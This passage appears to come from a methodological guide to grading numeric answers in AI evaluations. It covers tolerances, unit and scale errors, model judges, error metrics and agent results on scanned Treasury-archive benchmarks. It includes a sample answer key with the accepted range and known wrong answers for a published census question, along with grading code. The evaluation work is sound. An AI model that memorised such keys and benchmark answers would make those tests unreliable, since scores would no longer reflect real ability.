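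A precision rule that is too coarse can also pass wrong answers. A grader that rounded both the key and the answer to the nearest million euros would get 48 for both Arden and Boyle and accept a value from the wrong cell. The key should accept both roundings of a halfway value. To the nearest hundred, Python's decimal module rounds 48,250 to 48,200 by default because it rounds halves to the even digit, but many people would write 48,300.

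This Python function covers steps 2 to 6 for Arden's revenue, once the number and unit are in separate fields:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

EUR = {"EUR": Decimal(1), "thousand EUR": Decimal(1000), "million EUR": Decimal(1000000)}
KEY = Decimal("48317600")  # Arden, 2025Q3, in euros
OTHER = {Decimal("48371200"): "Boyle, 2025Q3", Decimal("50117600"): "Arden, 2026Q1"}

def grade(number, unit):
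    if unit not in EUR:
        return "unit missing or unknown"
    x = Decimal(number.replace(",", ""))
    amount = x * EUR[unit]
    if amount == KEY:
        return "correct"
    if amount == -KEY:
        return "sign error"
    if amount in OTHER:
        return "wrong cell: " + OTHER[amount]
    if x == 0:
        return "other value"
    half_step = Decimal(5).scaleb(x.normalize().as_tuple().exponent - 1) * EUR[unit]
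    for power in range(-9, 10):
        if abs(amount.scaleb(power) - KEY) <= half_step.scaleb(power):
            return "rounded" if power == 0 else "scale error"
    return "other value"

grade("48.3", "million EUR")       # rounded
grade("48,371.2", "thousand EUR")  # wrong cell: Boyle, 2025Q3
grade("48,317.6", "EUR")           # scale error
```

The variable half_step is half the place value of the answer's last non-zero digit. For "48.3 million" that is 50,000 euros, and the key is within that distance of the answer, so the function labels the answer as rounded. The loop makes the same check after shifting the decimal point, which catches a scale error even if the model also rounded. A person should review very short answers because they can match by accident. For example, "5 thousand EUR" would count as a scale error, since 48 million rounds to 50 million.

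Responses that the parser can't read need their own category. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, uses a second model to interpret unreadable multiple-choice answers. If that fails, it excludes the answer from the total instead of counting it as wrong. A model that gives 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 that nobody can parse scores 88.9% under that rule, but 80% if unreadable answers count as wrong. Either rule may be defensible, but the evaluator has to report the number of unreadable answers. The benchmark also records which method produced each verdict, so readers can separate answers the parser could read from those the second model had to interpret.

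### Exact arithmetic and large integers

Most programming languages store decimals in binary, which can't represent many of them exactly. Converting 1.005 GWh to megawatt-hours in binary gives 1004.9999999999999, so a correct answer of 1,005 fails an exact comparison. Decimal arithmetic avoids this when every conversion factor is a power of ten. For other factors, such as the 3.6 used to convert gigajoules to megawatt-hours, fractions are safer because they don't round the result to a fixed number of digits.

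A number in JSON can lose precision before the grader does any arithmetic. JSON sets no precision for numbers, and a discussion on a Rust programming forum, *[Serde-JSON] Numeric precision in the JSON format*, quotes the standard as letting implementations limit "the range and precision of numbers accepted". According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, programs that store numbers in the usual 64-bit floating-point format agree exactly on integers only between −(2^53) + 1 and 2^53 − 1 (9,007,199,254,740,991).

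64-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every integer above 2^53. TechEmpower gives the example of 2^53 + 1, which fits in a 64-bit integer but not in a 64-bit floating-point number, so JavaScript's JSON parser changes 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. Few company accounts contain numbers this large, but long identifiers do, and national accounts in a low-value currency may. If the evaluator's software alters the number before the model sees it, the model can copy its input perfectly and still be marked wrong. Jevko's *large numbers in json* (2022) recommends sending such numbers as strings.

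Python's standard JSON parser reads large integers exactly but converts a decimal such as 48317.6 to a binary approximation unless the evaluator passes `parse_float=Decimal`. Converting the parsed value to Decimal afterwards preserves the approximation.

### What a tolerance accepts

Suppose three models give three different answers for Arden's revenue, and the key is 48,317.6 thousand EUR:

| Answer | Relative error | 1% tolerance | 0.1% tolerance |
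|---|---|---|---|
| 48.3 million EUR | 0.036% | Pass | Pass |
| 48,371.2 thousand EUR (Boyle's revenue) | 0.111% | Pass | Fail |
| 48,317.6 EUR | 99.9% | Fail | Fail |
| 48,317.6 EUR, if the grader ignores powers of 1,000 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

No tolerance can separate rounding from wrong-cell errors in general, because the size of a wrong-cell error depends on the value in the other cell. A tolerance of 0.1% passes the rounded value and fails the wrong cell here only because the two cells happen to differ enough. If Boyle's revenue had been 48,320.0, it would have been only 0.005% away from the key, closer than the rounded value.

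Relative tolerances can also misgrade percentages. Arden's growth from 2025Q3 to 2026Q1 is 3.725%. A 0.1% tolerance rejects the correct answer 3.7%, which is off by 0.68% in relative terms. A 5% tolerance accepts 3.6%, which is off by 3.4% because the model divided by the wrong quarter's revenue. A precision rule grades both answers correctly, since the key rounded to one decimal place is 3.7, which matches the first answer but not the second.

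Relative error also works poorly when the correct answer is zero or close to it. It is undefined at zero, and when the answer is a small difference between large numbers, harmless rounding can produce a large relative error. Those questions need an absolute error limit, such as half a unit in the last required digit.

### Grading rules in use

Published graders would score these examples differently. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long answers about company reports, extracts every number from an answer and matches it to the reference numbers with a 1% tolerance. It also tries multiplying or dividing the number by 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000. This sensibly lets "3 million" match "3,000 thousands", but it also lets a number match when the model has dropped the word "thousand". Tenfold errors still fail because 10 isn't one of the factors.

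Graders of chart questions conventionally accept numeric answers within 5% of the key. Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues (2025) list nine earlier works that use this tolerance in *ChartAgent*. In their own grader, GPT-4o converts scales and strips units in both the answer and the key, and a program then applies the 5% limit. They checked 100 examples from each of two datasets and found GPT-4o's conversions accurate in over 97% of cases. However, one of their examples of a correct conversion changes a response of "5K" to 5 to match a key of 5, which hides a scale error unless the chart's axis is in thousands.

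They also scored the same models at six tolerances, which shows how much the choice can matter:

| Model | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| DePlot | 26.0% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 43.2% |

ChartAgent, the paper's own system, measures bars and pie slices in the image. It leads GPT-4o by one point at 0.1% tolerance and by 17 points at 5%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the tolerance. The 5% column also has a problem, because DePlot scores lower at 10% than at 5%, and a wider tolerance can't lower a score on the same answers. The 5% figures probably come from a different run or a different version of the grader.

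*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests models' recall of facts from memory, sets a range for each question instead. Answers must match exactly for counts up to 50 and for inherently exact quantities. Answers for other quantities up to 10,000 may be off by about 1% in either direction, and those for larger quantities by about 5%. The answer key includes the limits, for example "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)".

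*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long data analyses. Its judge model must compare every digit and allow no rounding unless the answer key states a tolerance, but it may ignore percent signs, currency symbols and surrounding text. An answer of 25 therefore matches a key of 25%, while the mathematically equal 0.25 doesn't.

Cho and Sun rewrote the MultiHiertt grading rules after finding problems with signs, units and precision. If the question specifies a precision, the grader uses it. Otherwise, counts must be exact, and the grader checks percentages to one decimal place, per-share figures to two, and sums of money to a whole number of the unit the question asks for. Other calculated values need two correct significant digits. The grader keeps minus signs and accepts unit conversions that the financial context supports.

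If the question asks for Arden's revenue in thousands of euros, these rules would treat the three answers as follows:

| Rule | 48.3 million EUR | 48,371.2 thousand EUR | 48,317.6 EUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues: 1% and a list of scale factors | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Srishankar and colleagues: 5% after clean-up | Pass | Pass | Depends on the clean-up |
| Haas and colleagues: 5% range for a large value | Pass | Pass | Fail |
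| Xu and colleagues: exact digits, unit text ignored | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Cho and Sun: nearest whole requested unit | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only Cho and Sun's rule marks both the wrong-cell answer and the scale error as incorrect. The rule would be weaker if the question asked for millions of euros, because it would then accept "48 million" and nobody could tell which factory the model had read.

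### The case for leniency

The looser rules are still reasonable for their own purposes. In an example from Haas and colleagues, the answer key gave 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model answered 2,111,532, and the original grader marked it wrong over a difference of 46. When the model has to recall a figure and published sources disagree slightly, strict grading mostly measures which source the question writer happened to use. Rewriting the keys as ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. Similarly, a chart without labels has no exact value to read, so anyone would have to estimate.

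Strict graders can also be badly wrong about calculated answers. Even with the improved rules, Cho and Sun's automatic grader passed only 25,117 of 84,950 answers to the MultiHiertt questions, or 30%. They then had an AI agent check answers against the original reports, with a researcher deciding the ambiguous cases. This raised the number marked correct to 70,202, or 83%. The review regraded 45,275 answers from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong.

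This is a large correction, but it should be discounted somewhat. The 84,950 answers are ten successive attempts at each of 8,495 questions, so one ruling on a repeated answer could change up to ten verdicts. Some of the errors were in the benchmark's keys, not the grader. One key was −252 million because it left out two items, and the correct total was −198 million. The reviewer was also mostly a model, and Cho and Sun don't report how often it was wrong. Still, an evaluator who had published the first figure would have reported that the system got most answers wrong when it got most of them right.

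The case for accepting near misses is weak when a question only asks for a value recorded in the table. The model was given the exact value, and a close number may come from another row. The tolerance should depend on how precisely the question determines its answer. Scoring should require an exact match for a recorded value, a match to the required decimal places for a calculation, and a number within a range for an estimate.

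### Model judges

Numeric answers are hard to score automatically when the response is a paragraph. Older measures of text similarity don't help, because changing a number in a sentence barely changes the score. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, give the example of a city with 1,375 inhabitants. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, gave 0.83 to a response with the right population and 0.81 to one that said 45,000. On another question, the wrong response scored slightly higher than the right one.

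A model judge is given the question, the answer key and the response, and decides whether the response matches the key. It can match "the figure comes to 1,375 people" to "1,375" without a rule for every phrasing. Wolff and Hulsebos tested Qwen2.5-32B as a judge on 350 responses about tables, half of them written to give a wrong value. It accepted 0.8% of the wrong responses and rejected 4.2% of the right ones. But each wrong value was picked at random from the same column, so the test gives little evidence about how well the judge catches wrong values that are close to the right one.

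Xu and colleagues had three people check 450 verdicts by the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to these checkers, the judge accepted 22 of 234 wrong answers (9.4%) and rejected 9 of 216 right ones (4.2%). The checkers followed the same instructions as the judge, including the one about ignoring percent signs, so the audit measured how well the judge applied the rules but couldn't detect faults in them.

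A judge that rejects 4.2% of right answers can greatly overstate the error rate of an accurate model. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 lookups right, a judge with the error rates Wolff and Hulsebos reported would reject about 41 of the right answers and catch all 20 real errors. The evaluator would then report an error rate of about 6% instead of 2%, and two-thirds of the reported errors would be the judge's mistakes.

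Which way a judge errs depends on the task:

- Srishankar and colleagues told a judge to apply the 5% limit itself. For all ten models they list, it gave higher scores than a program did, by 3.5 to 6.6 points, because it often let larger errors through.
- *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by its three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers.
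- In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the judges were too strict. They gave no marks to answers within normal rounding or conversion tolerances, such as an exactly calculated 9.361 yards, that a human marker had accepted.

The physics study also gave the judges slightly altered, false solutions to grade against. On five questions, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes a majority vote among judges from three companies, which should help when only one judge is wrong but wouldn't have helped here, since the judges agreed.

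A language model may judge whole-number answers nearly as well as a program does. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of fixed rules on questions with integer answers, and the two agreed 99.31% of the time. The paper reports no systematic tendency in the disagreements, but GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 of them and stricter in 132. The rules could find a final answer in only 74.1% of the responses, so the agreement rate leaves out the untidy responses, for which a model judge is most useful.

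Instructions about units need to be explicit. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) uses a finance rubric that gives zero for a wrong unit or scale, and for an ambiguous one when the question requires a unit. A judge using that rubric should fail "48,317.6 euros", but one following the instructions in *LongDS-Bench* could accept it.

Many evaluators run a program first and use the judge as a fallback. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the judge only when an answer fails an exact match. This saves money and recovers correct answers in unexpected wording. It also means that the judge can only raise the score. For numbers, it is safer to have the judge copy out the final number and its unit word for word, and have the program convert and compare them.

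A program has to parse the judge's verdict, which is also text. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a judge appeared to find 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers. The parser had searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, so it also counted INCORRECT verdicts as correct. The researchers noticed the error because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves. They had saved every response, so they could regrade them in a few minutes without running the models again.

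### Reporting the size of an error

Any pass mark scores a slightly wrong answer the same as a wildly wrong one. In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) argue that this hides what matters in use. One of their examples asks how many hours before an anaesthetic a patient should stop taking a drug. The correct answer is 8. Answering 24 is a much larger error than being 2 hours off on a time difference of 3 hours, but exact match counts each as one failure.

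They tested six open models on 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations, and scored them with two measures from forecasting. The first is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. With y for the key and ŷ for the model's answer, it is the average over all questions of:

100% × |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

The first measure runs from 0% to 100%, and an unreadable answer counts as 100%. The second, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides each error by a typical spread of the correct answers. An error of nine years therefore counts for more in a set of questions about sports careers than in one about ancient history.

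Llama-3.3-70B had the most exact matches, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest sMAPE, partly because Llama-3.3-70B occasionally made huge mistakes, such as giving 0.057 days instead of 418 for a flight to Mars. MASE changed the order more, moving Llama-3.1-8B from last place to second. Abbood and colleagues suspect that synthetic training data made the other models worse at judging which dates are plausible, though they did not test this by training models with and without it. They also found that 49% of all errors on questions about Wikipedia tables were off by exactly one, often because the question was ambiguous. For instance, a person's birth year alone leaves two possible ages.

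Error size is a good measure for estimates, and it can mislead badly for lookups. If a model gives Boyle's revenue every time someone asks for Arden's, its sMAPE is:

100% × 53.6 / (48,371.2 + 48,317.6) = 0.055%

Another model answers 999 of 1,000 such questions perfectly and writes "euros" instead of "thousand euros" in the other. That one answer has an sMAPE of 99.8%, so the model's average is 0.0998%. By this measure, it ranks below the model that never finds the right cell.

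Averages also depend on how the measure handles awkward cases. MASE needs a sensible group of questions to calculate the spread from, and Abbood and colleagues had to separate ages from calendar years because averaging the two is meaningless. For lookups, the evaluator can report the exact-match rate first and then describe the errors: how many fall within 1%, how many are off by a power of ten, and what the largest one is.

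### Reporting the results

A single accuracy figure can't tell a reader what to fix. Suppose two models each answer 270 of 300 lookups correctly:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value, unit and precision | 270 | 270 |
| Right cell, unit missing or wrong | 27 | 3 |
| Right cell, unrequested rounding | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong cell | 2 | 26 |

Models A and B both score 90%. Model A finds the right cell 99.3% of the time, and a required unit field or a conversion program might remove most of its errors. Model B finds the right cell only 91.3% of the time, and neither remedy would help. The evaluator should therefore report separate rates for value, unit and precision, as well as the share of answers that get all three right.

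Each error rate needs a confidence interval. For 30 errors in 300 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is 7.1% to 13.9%. A perfect score on 300 independent questions, as with the cell lookups earlier, still allows a true error rate of up to about 1%, because a model with that rate would make no mistakes 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). A single error raises that upper limit to about 1.6%. Cho and Sun use the same kind of calculation to decide whether a system's error rate is below a given threshold.

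These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they aren't if many of them share a table. Xu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single questions. Their tasks contain 33 questions on average, but the sports category has only three tasks, so the interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 31.9% there runs from 0% to 64.3%. Asking more questions about the same three datasets would do little to narrow that interval.

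Two models that answer the same questions call for a paired test. Here is an invented result for 300 questions:

| | Model D right | Model D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model C right | 262 | 18 |
| Model C wrong | 6 | 14 |

Model C scores 93.3% and model D 89.3% on the same 300 questions. Both models got the same result on 276 of these, so McNemar's test compares them using only the other 24, which split 18 to 6 in favour of C. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 0.023. The estimated difference is 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 7.2. A test that treats the two scores as separate samples ignores this pairing and gives a p-value of 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant.

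The same version of the grader should score both models, with the same rules for unreadable answers. The 24 questions on which the models differ are also the ones to read by hand, because a parser that misreads one model's formatting would produce this kind of uneven split.

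## Writing answer keys for real records, and what current agents score

When a program generates a test table, the evaluator knows the right answer because the program put it there. Real records need more work because two documents may give different values for the same amount, the figure on the page may be a misprint, and the agent (a model that works in steps with tools such as file search) often has to find the page first.

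### What real records add

Three benchmarks built on US Treasury archives show most of the complications. *OfficeQA Pro* uses the Treasury's bulletins, which began in 1939. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor based on federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) has 70 questions about scans of the same accounts. The last example below comes from a study of Indian mutual funds.

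| Complication | Example | What the key needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing units | A bulletin table from 1941 is in thousands of dollars, and one from 1980 is in millions | The unit of each source table |
| Revised figures | The December 2013 bulletin changed three monthly values from the September issue | The issue, and whether the question wants the first or the latest value |
| Changing periods | The accounts moved from calendar years to fiscal years in the nineteenth century | The start and end of the period |
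| Footnotes and abbreviations | In 1793, "do." meant "ditto", so a row's label is in the row above | The full label |
| Misprints | A 1979 subtotal is about $10,000 less than the sum of its rows | The printed value, the corrected value and the reason |
| Several fair readings | A fund's return depends on which version of the fund the investor holds | A value for each reading |

Revised figures are easy to mistake for numerical errors because the old and new values are often close. In *OfficeQA Pro*, agents often stopped at the first plausible figure, even when the researchers had told them to use the latest.

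### The census question

One question by Tambi and colleagues asks how much net outlays for the Census Bureau's salaries and expenses account changed from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1980, as a percentage to two decimal places. The 1979 volume has a subtotal of $50,521,194.74. However, the account's own rows add up to $50,531,194.75, and subtracting the amount withdrawn from the appropriation gives the same figure. The 1980 amount is $55,134,857.17, so there are two possible results:

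- With the printed subtotal: (55,134,857.17 − 50,521,194.74) / 50,521,194.74 = 9.13%
- With the sum of the rows: (55,134,857.17 − 50,531,194.75) / 50,531,194.75 = 9.11%

The key is 9.11%. Ten agents tried the question three times each, and 17 of the 30 attempts were right. Another 8 gave 9.13%.

A full key for this question could look like this. The layout and the last two wrong answers are invented, and the rest comes from the published example.

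```json
{
  "sources": [
    {"volume": "Combined Statement 1979", "printed_page": 194,
     "row": "Census Bureau, salaries and expenses, subtotal", "column": "net outlays",
     "unit": "USD", "printed": "50521194.74", "used": "50531194.75",
     "reason": "subtotal contradicts its own rows"},
    {"volume": "Combined Statement 1980", "printed_page": 190,
     "row": "Census Bureau, salaries and expenses, subtotal", "column": "net outlays",
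     "unit": "USD", "used": "55134857.17"}
  ],
  "period": "fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1980",
  "unit": "percent of the fiscal 1979 amount",
  "precision": "two decimal places",
  "answer": "9.11",
  "accepted": ["9.1054", "9.1146"],
  "known_wrong": {
    "9.13": "used the misprinted subtotal",
    "8.35": "divided by the fiscal 1980 amount",
    "-9.11": "reversed the sign"
  }
}
```

A program should calculate the answer from the source figures and check that the range excludes every known wrong answer:

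```python
from decimal import Decimal as D

later, printed, rows = D("55134857.17"), D("50521194.74"), D("50531194.75")
low, high = D("9.1054"), D("9.1146")

def change(base):
    return round((later - base) / base * 100, 2)

assert low <= change(rows) <= high          # 9.11 passes
assert not low <= change(printed) <= high   # 9.13 fails
```

It is debatable whether 9.13% should fail. The researchers told agents to base every figure on the documents and to prefer later revisions, but not what to do when a figure contradicts its table. Someone checking a quotation from the 1979 volume would want the printed subtotal. In 7 of the 70 tasks, the printed figure disagrees with the table's totals, and the answer key uses the totals. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts on those tasks and 41% on the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the key's answer, but the agent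 reported the printed figure anyway. Stating the rule in the question would show whether such agents had missed the contradiction or had chosen to report the printed figure.

### How wide the accepted range can be

The range has to be narrower than the distance to the nearest plausible wrong answer. If k is the key and w is that wrong answer, the tolerance must be smaller than |w − k| / |k|. For the three questions that Tambi and colleagues published, this limit varies enormously:

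| Question | Key | Closest published wrong answer | Limit on the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in census outlays | 9.11% | 9.13% | 0.22% |
| Balance of state unemployment accounts, 1945 | $6,679,298,407.45 | $6,679,296,407.45 | 0.00003% |
| Change in State Department appropriations, 1923 to 1924 | −$26,840.92 | −$21,840.92 | 18.6% |

In the second question, a faint 8 on the scan looks like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave the lower figure. Every percentage tolerance in the previous section would accept that wrong answer. The benchmark therefore gives each question its own range, usually about a dollar either way for dollar amounts and a small fraction of a percent for other answers. The dollar ranges would still accept an answer with a misread cents digit.

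In the third question, subtraction magnifies small input errors, just as it magnifies early rounding errors, so the limit is less generous than it looks. Seven attempts put the 1923 total at $8,678,393.16 instead of $8,768,393.16, and this 1% error turned a fall of $26,841 into a rise of $63,159.

Tambi and colleagues also gave the answer keys to a model judge, which marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off. Their grader is a program that reads the number on the reply's final line and never converts units, so the question has to specify the unit.

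### Building and checking the keys

Tambi and colleagues built their keys in this order:

1. A script searched the archive's tables for cells that the row or column totals could confirm.
2. A model wrote a question for each cell, a program that calculates the answer, and a list of plausible wrong answers.
3. The program checked the totals and the accepted range.
4. A different model tried the draft questions. It solved 23 and gave a listed wrong answer on 39.
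5. Models reread the source cells on high-resolution scans, and the researchers reviewed every task.

All 70 keys passed the fifth step, and the researchers reworded eight questions that could be read two ways. But models, chiefly Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the rereading, and Opus 5.5 was also the top-scoring agent. If it consistently misreads a digit, that digit could be wrong in both the key and its answers, although the check against the totals makes this less likely.

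The lists of wrong answers were better for setting ranges than for predicting mistakes. They contained 303 entries, and agents gave only 20 of them. Four or more agents agreed on 38 wrong numbers, and 29 of those were not on the lists. This may be because the drafting models worked from a text version of the archive, while the agents read the scans with a different tool, which produced different misreadings. After a first run, an evaluator should add common wrong answers to the key and check that none is a fair answer the key missed.

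Deriving the answer a second time, independently, can reveal faults that rereading the cells would miss. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates professional research tasks, gave a second model the evidence without the answer and had it derive the answer again. Comparing the two answers revealed faults in 5.9% of the candidate finance tasks themselves. Across all checks, the most common reason for repairs was a mismatch between the question and its scoring rules, such as requiring more precision than the sources support. Finance experts later reviewed 186 finished tasks and confirmed substantive problems in 12, of which 9 concerned fair scoring.

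### Questions with more than one fair reading

A number can match its source exactly and still answer a different question. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this with Indian mutual funds. Investors can buy each fund as a Direct plan or as a Regular plan, which includes a distributor's commission. The researchers calculated five defensible answers to "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?":

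| Reading | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Regular plan, three years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, three years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan with payouts, three years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, monthly investments, five years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one investment, five years | 15.67% |

A 5% tolerance around 14.72% would accept anything from 13.98% to 15.46%, including the figure for the plan with payouts. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing a question that specifies the plan, the period and the way of investing. If the evaluator wants to test how a model handles the vague version, the answer key needs a separate value for each reading. The model should state which reading it used and name the alternatives that matter.

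Ambiguous field names cause a related error. In one experiment, a lookup tool returned a single record such as {"category": "Equity", "growth": 84955}. The question asked for the net inflow of money, but `growth` was the month's change in total assets, which also depends on market prices. GPT-4.1 reported the net inflow as 84,955 crore rupees (about 850 billion), 2.9 times the true amount.

Three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 with records like this, and 7 out of 126 when given every candidate figure, clearly labeled. Of five other models, four got 99 to 113 of the 126 wrong and GPT-6.1 Sol got 38. The single record never contained the requested figure, so the right response was to point this out or ask. Yadav and colleagues designed the experiment to show how the error arises, so its rates don't apply to ordinary data.

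Clearer field names helped only in some cases. With three small models, renaming the field reduced mislabelled answers from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method. When the record held a closely related measure, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, mislabelled answers fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72.

These answers also pass when a grader only compares the number with the data. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging with access to the data, identified the mislabelling in 23 of 44 such answers. Given a short definition of each field, it identified 40 but also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers. Even with the definitions, it passed 42 of 52 answers that assumed one reading of a vague question without stating it. Yadav and colleagues recommend calculating a reference for every reading, but they did not test whether this would help a judge.

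### Scores on scanned archives

In *TreasuryQA Bench*, agents had to find the right file among 1,435 scanned volumes in a simulated Dropbox folder, read the pages with a text-recognition service, and reply with one number within 30 minutes. The tests ran in October 2026. Each agent made three attempts at each of the 70 tasks:

| Agent | Attempts solved | Clear scans | Very blurry scans | Tasks solved all three times |
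|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 62% | 60% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% | 55% | 50% | 45.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% | 73% | 25% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0% | 55% | 37% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54% | 12% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1% | 40% | 20% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6% | 40% | 5% | 18.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1% | 37% | 7% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1% | 21% | 3% | 4.3% |
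| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% | 24% | 3% | 8.6% |

The gap between the top two is not statistically significant, but they fail in different ways. When Gemini 4 Argon gave a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, more than a quarter of Argon's attempts ran out of time. Someone who can wait longer, or who minds a wrong figure more than a missing one, might prefer Argon despite its lower score.

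About three quarters of the 1,269 failed attempts gave a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers differed from the answer key in a single digit. Asking the same agent again was a poor way to catch these errors because it tended to make the same mistake. Asking several agents would not have solved this either, since another agent gave the same wrong number in 62% of cases and the most common answer was wrong on 20 tasks.

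Agents solved 63.3% of attempts on percentage changes but only 37.1% on reading a single printed figure. This doesn't show that percentages are easier for the agents, because the percentage questions had fewer very blurry scans (20% against 43%) and their answers were less sensitive to small misreadings. Misreading an 8 as a 6 in the thousands of a $6.7 billion balance makes a dollar answer wrong, but would rarely change a percentage rounded to two decimals.

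These tasks are harder to read than a typical page from the archive because the researchers chose cells they could confirm from totals, which favoured faint figures. They did not compare the agents with people. They work at Veris AI, which makes the simulated Dropbox, and released the benchmark with Reducto, whose text-recognition service every agent used.

### OfficeQA Pro and its successor

*OfficeQA Pro*, from March 2026, has 133 questions on 89,000 pages of Treasury bulletins. Its main score requires an exact match. Databricks' researchers compared agents that had the whole archive with agents that had only the right pages, using either the original PDFs or text from Databricks' own parser, which the company sells:

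| Agent | Whole archive, PDF | Whole archive, parsed | Right pages, PDF | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 34.1% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 59.6% |

The paper's headline relative gain from parsing, 16.1%, matches the average gain for agents that already had the right pages. For agents given the whole archive, parsing raised the average from 34.1% to 46.6%, a relative gain of 37%. The choice of parser also made a large difference. In a separate test with the researchers' own agent, accuracy averaged 50.4% with the Databricks parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. This comparison comes from a company that sells one of the three parsers, so an independent one would be useful.

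The paper also plots accuracy at tolerances of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Loose tolerances can mark estimates and errors as correct. Models with no documents answered fewer than 3% of questions exactly, but 17% to 24% of their answers were within 5% of the correct value. Some of these were estimates from remembered figures. In one case, models used the wrong definition of federal debt and were only about 0.5% off.

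The scores are low partly because Databricks removed the 113 questions that two earlier agents both answered correctly. The remaining 133 therefore overstate how often an agent would fail on ordinary questions about the archive. The agents were still faster and more accurate than the human annotators who tried the benchmark. Later scores may be based on a different selection of questions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, uses 50 hard and 50 easy questions, so its results aren't comparable with those above.

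The second version has 90 questions, again with no tolerance. Each needs an average of 6.7 source documents, compared with about 2 in the original. Databricks used it for a competition between 11 academic teams, and also tested its own commercial agent, Genie, against the makers' own tools, Claude Code and Codex:

| Who took the test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five models in their makers' tools | 26.0% |
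| The same five models in Genie | 50.0% |
| Four models in their makers' tools | 37.5% |
| The same four models in Genie | 52.8% |
| 11 competition teams | 41.1% |

The makers' tools have two averages because the two groups of models differ. The group of four consists of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best competition team answered 57 of 90 questions correctly (63.3%), and the best Genie configuration answered 54 (60%). With so few questions, the 95% interval for the winning score runs from about 53% to 73%, so a gap of three questions is weak evidence that one system is better than the other.

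Databricks sells both Genie and the parser that Genie uses, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, for instance, often got stuck in loops while trying to parse documents. Giving it parsed text might have prevented this, even without Genie. A fairer test of Genie would give the same parsed text to every agent.

### How much of the failure is numerical

None of these scores directly measures the errors that a test on a clean table would find. An agent can fail because it opened the wrong volume, because the text-recognition software changed a digit, or because it read the correct text and then used the wrong row or unit. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribing a clearly readable growth figure of +11% as 112%. An evaluator who saw only the answer 112% might suspect a scale error, although the model had misread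 the image.

Published error categories come close to answering the question, but each mixes several causes:

| Source | Closest category | Why it can't isolate numerical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tambi and colleagues | Misread digits, 36% of failures | Includes digits that the text-recognition service got wrong; units have no category of their own |
| Chen and colleagues | Computation or units, 32.6% of failed answers | Combines two kinds of error, and most answers have other faults too |
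| *OfficeQA Pro* | Early rounding or wrong formulas, most of the errors left with the right pages and parsed text | Combines a numerical error with a choice of method |
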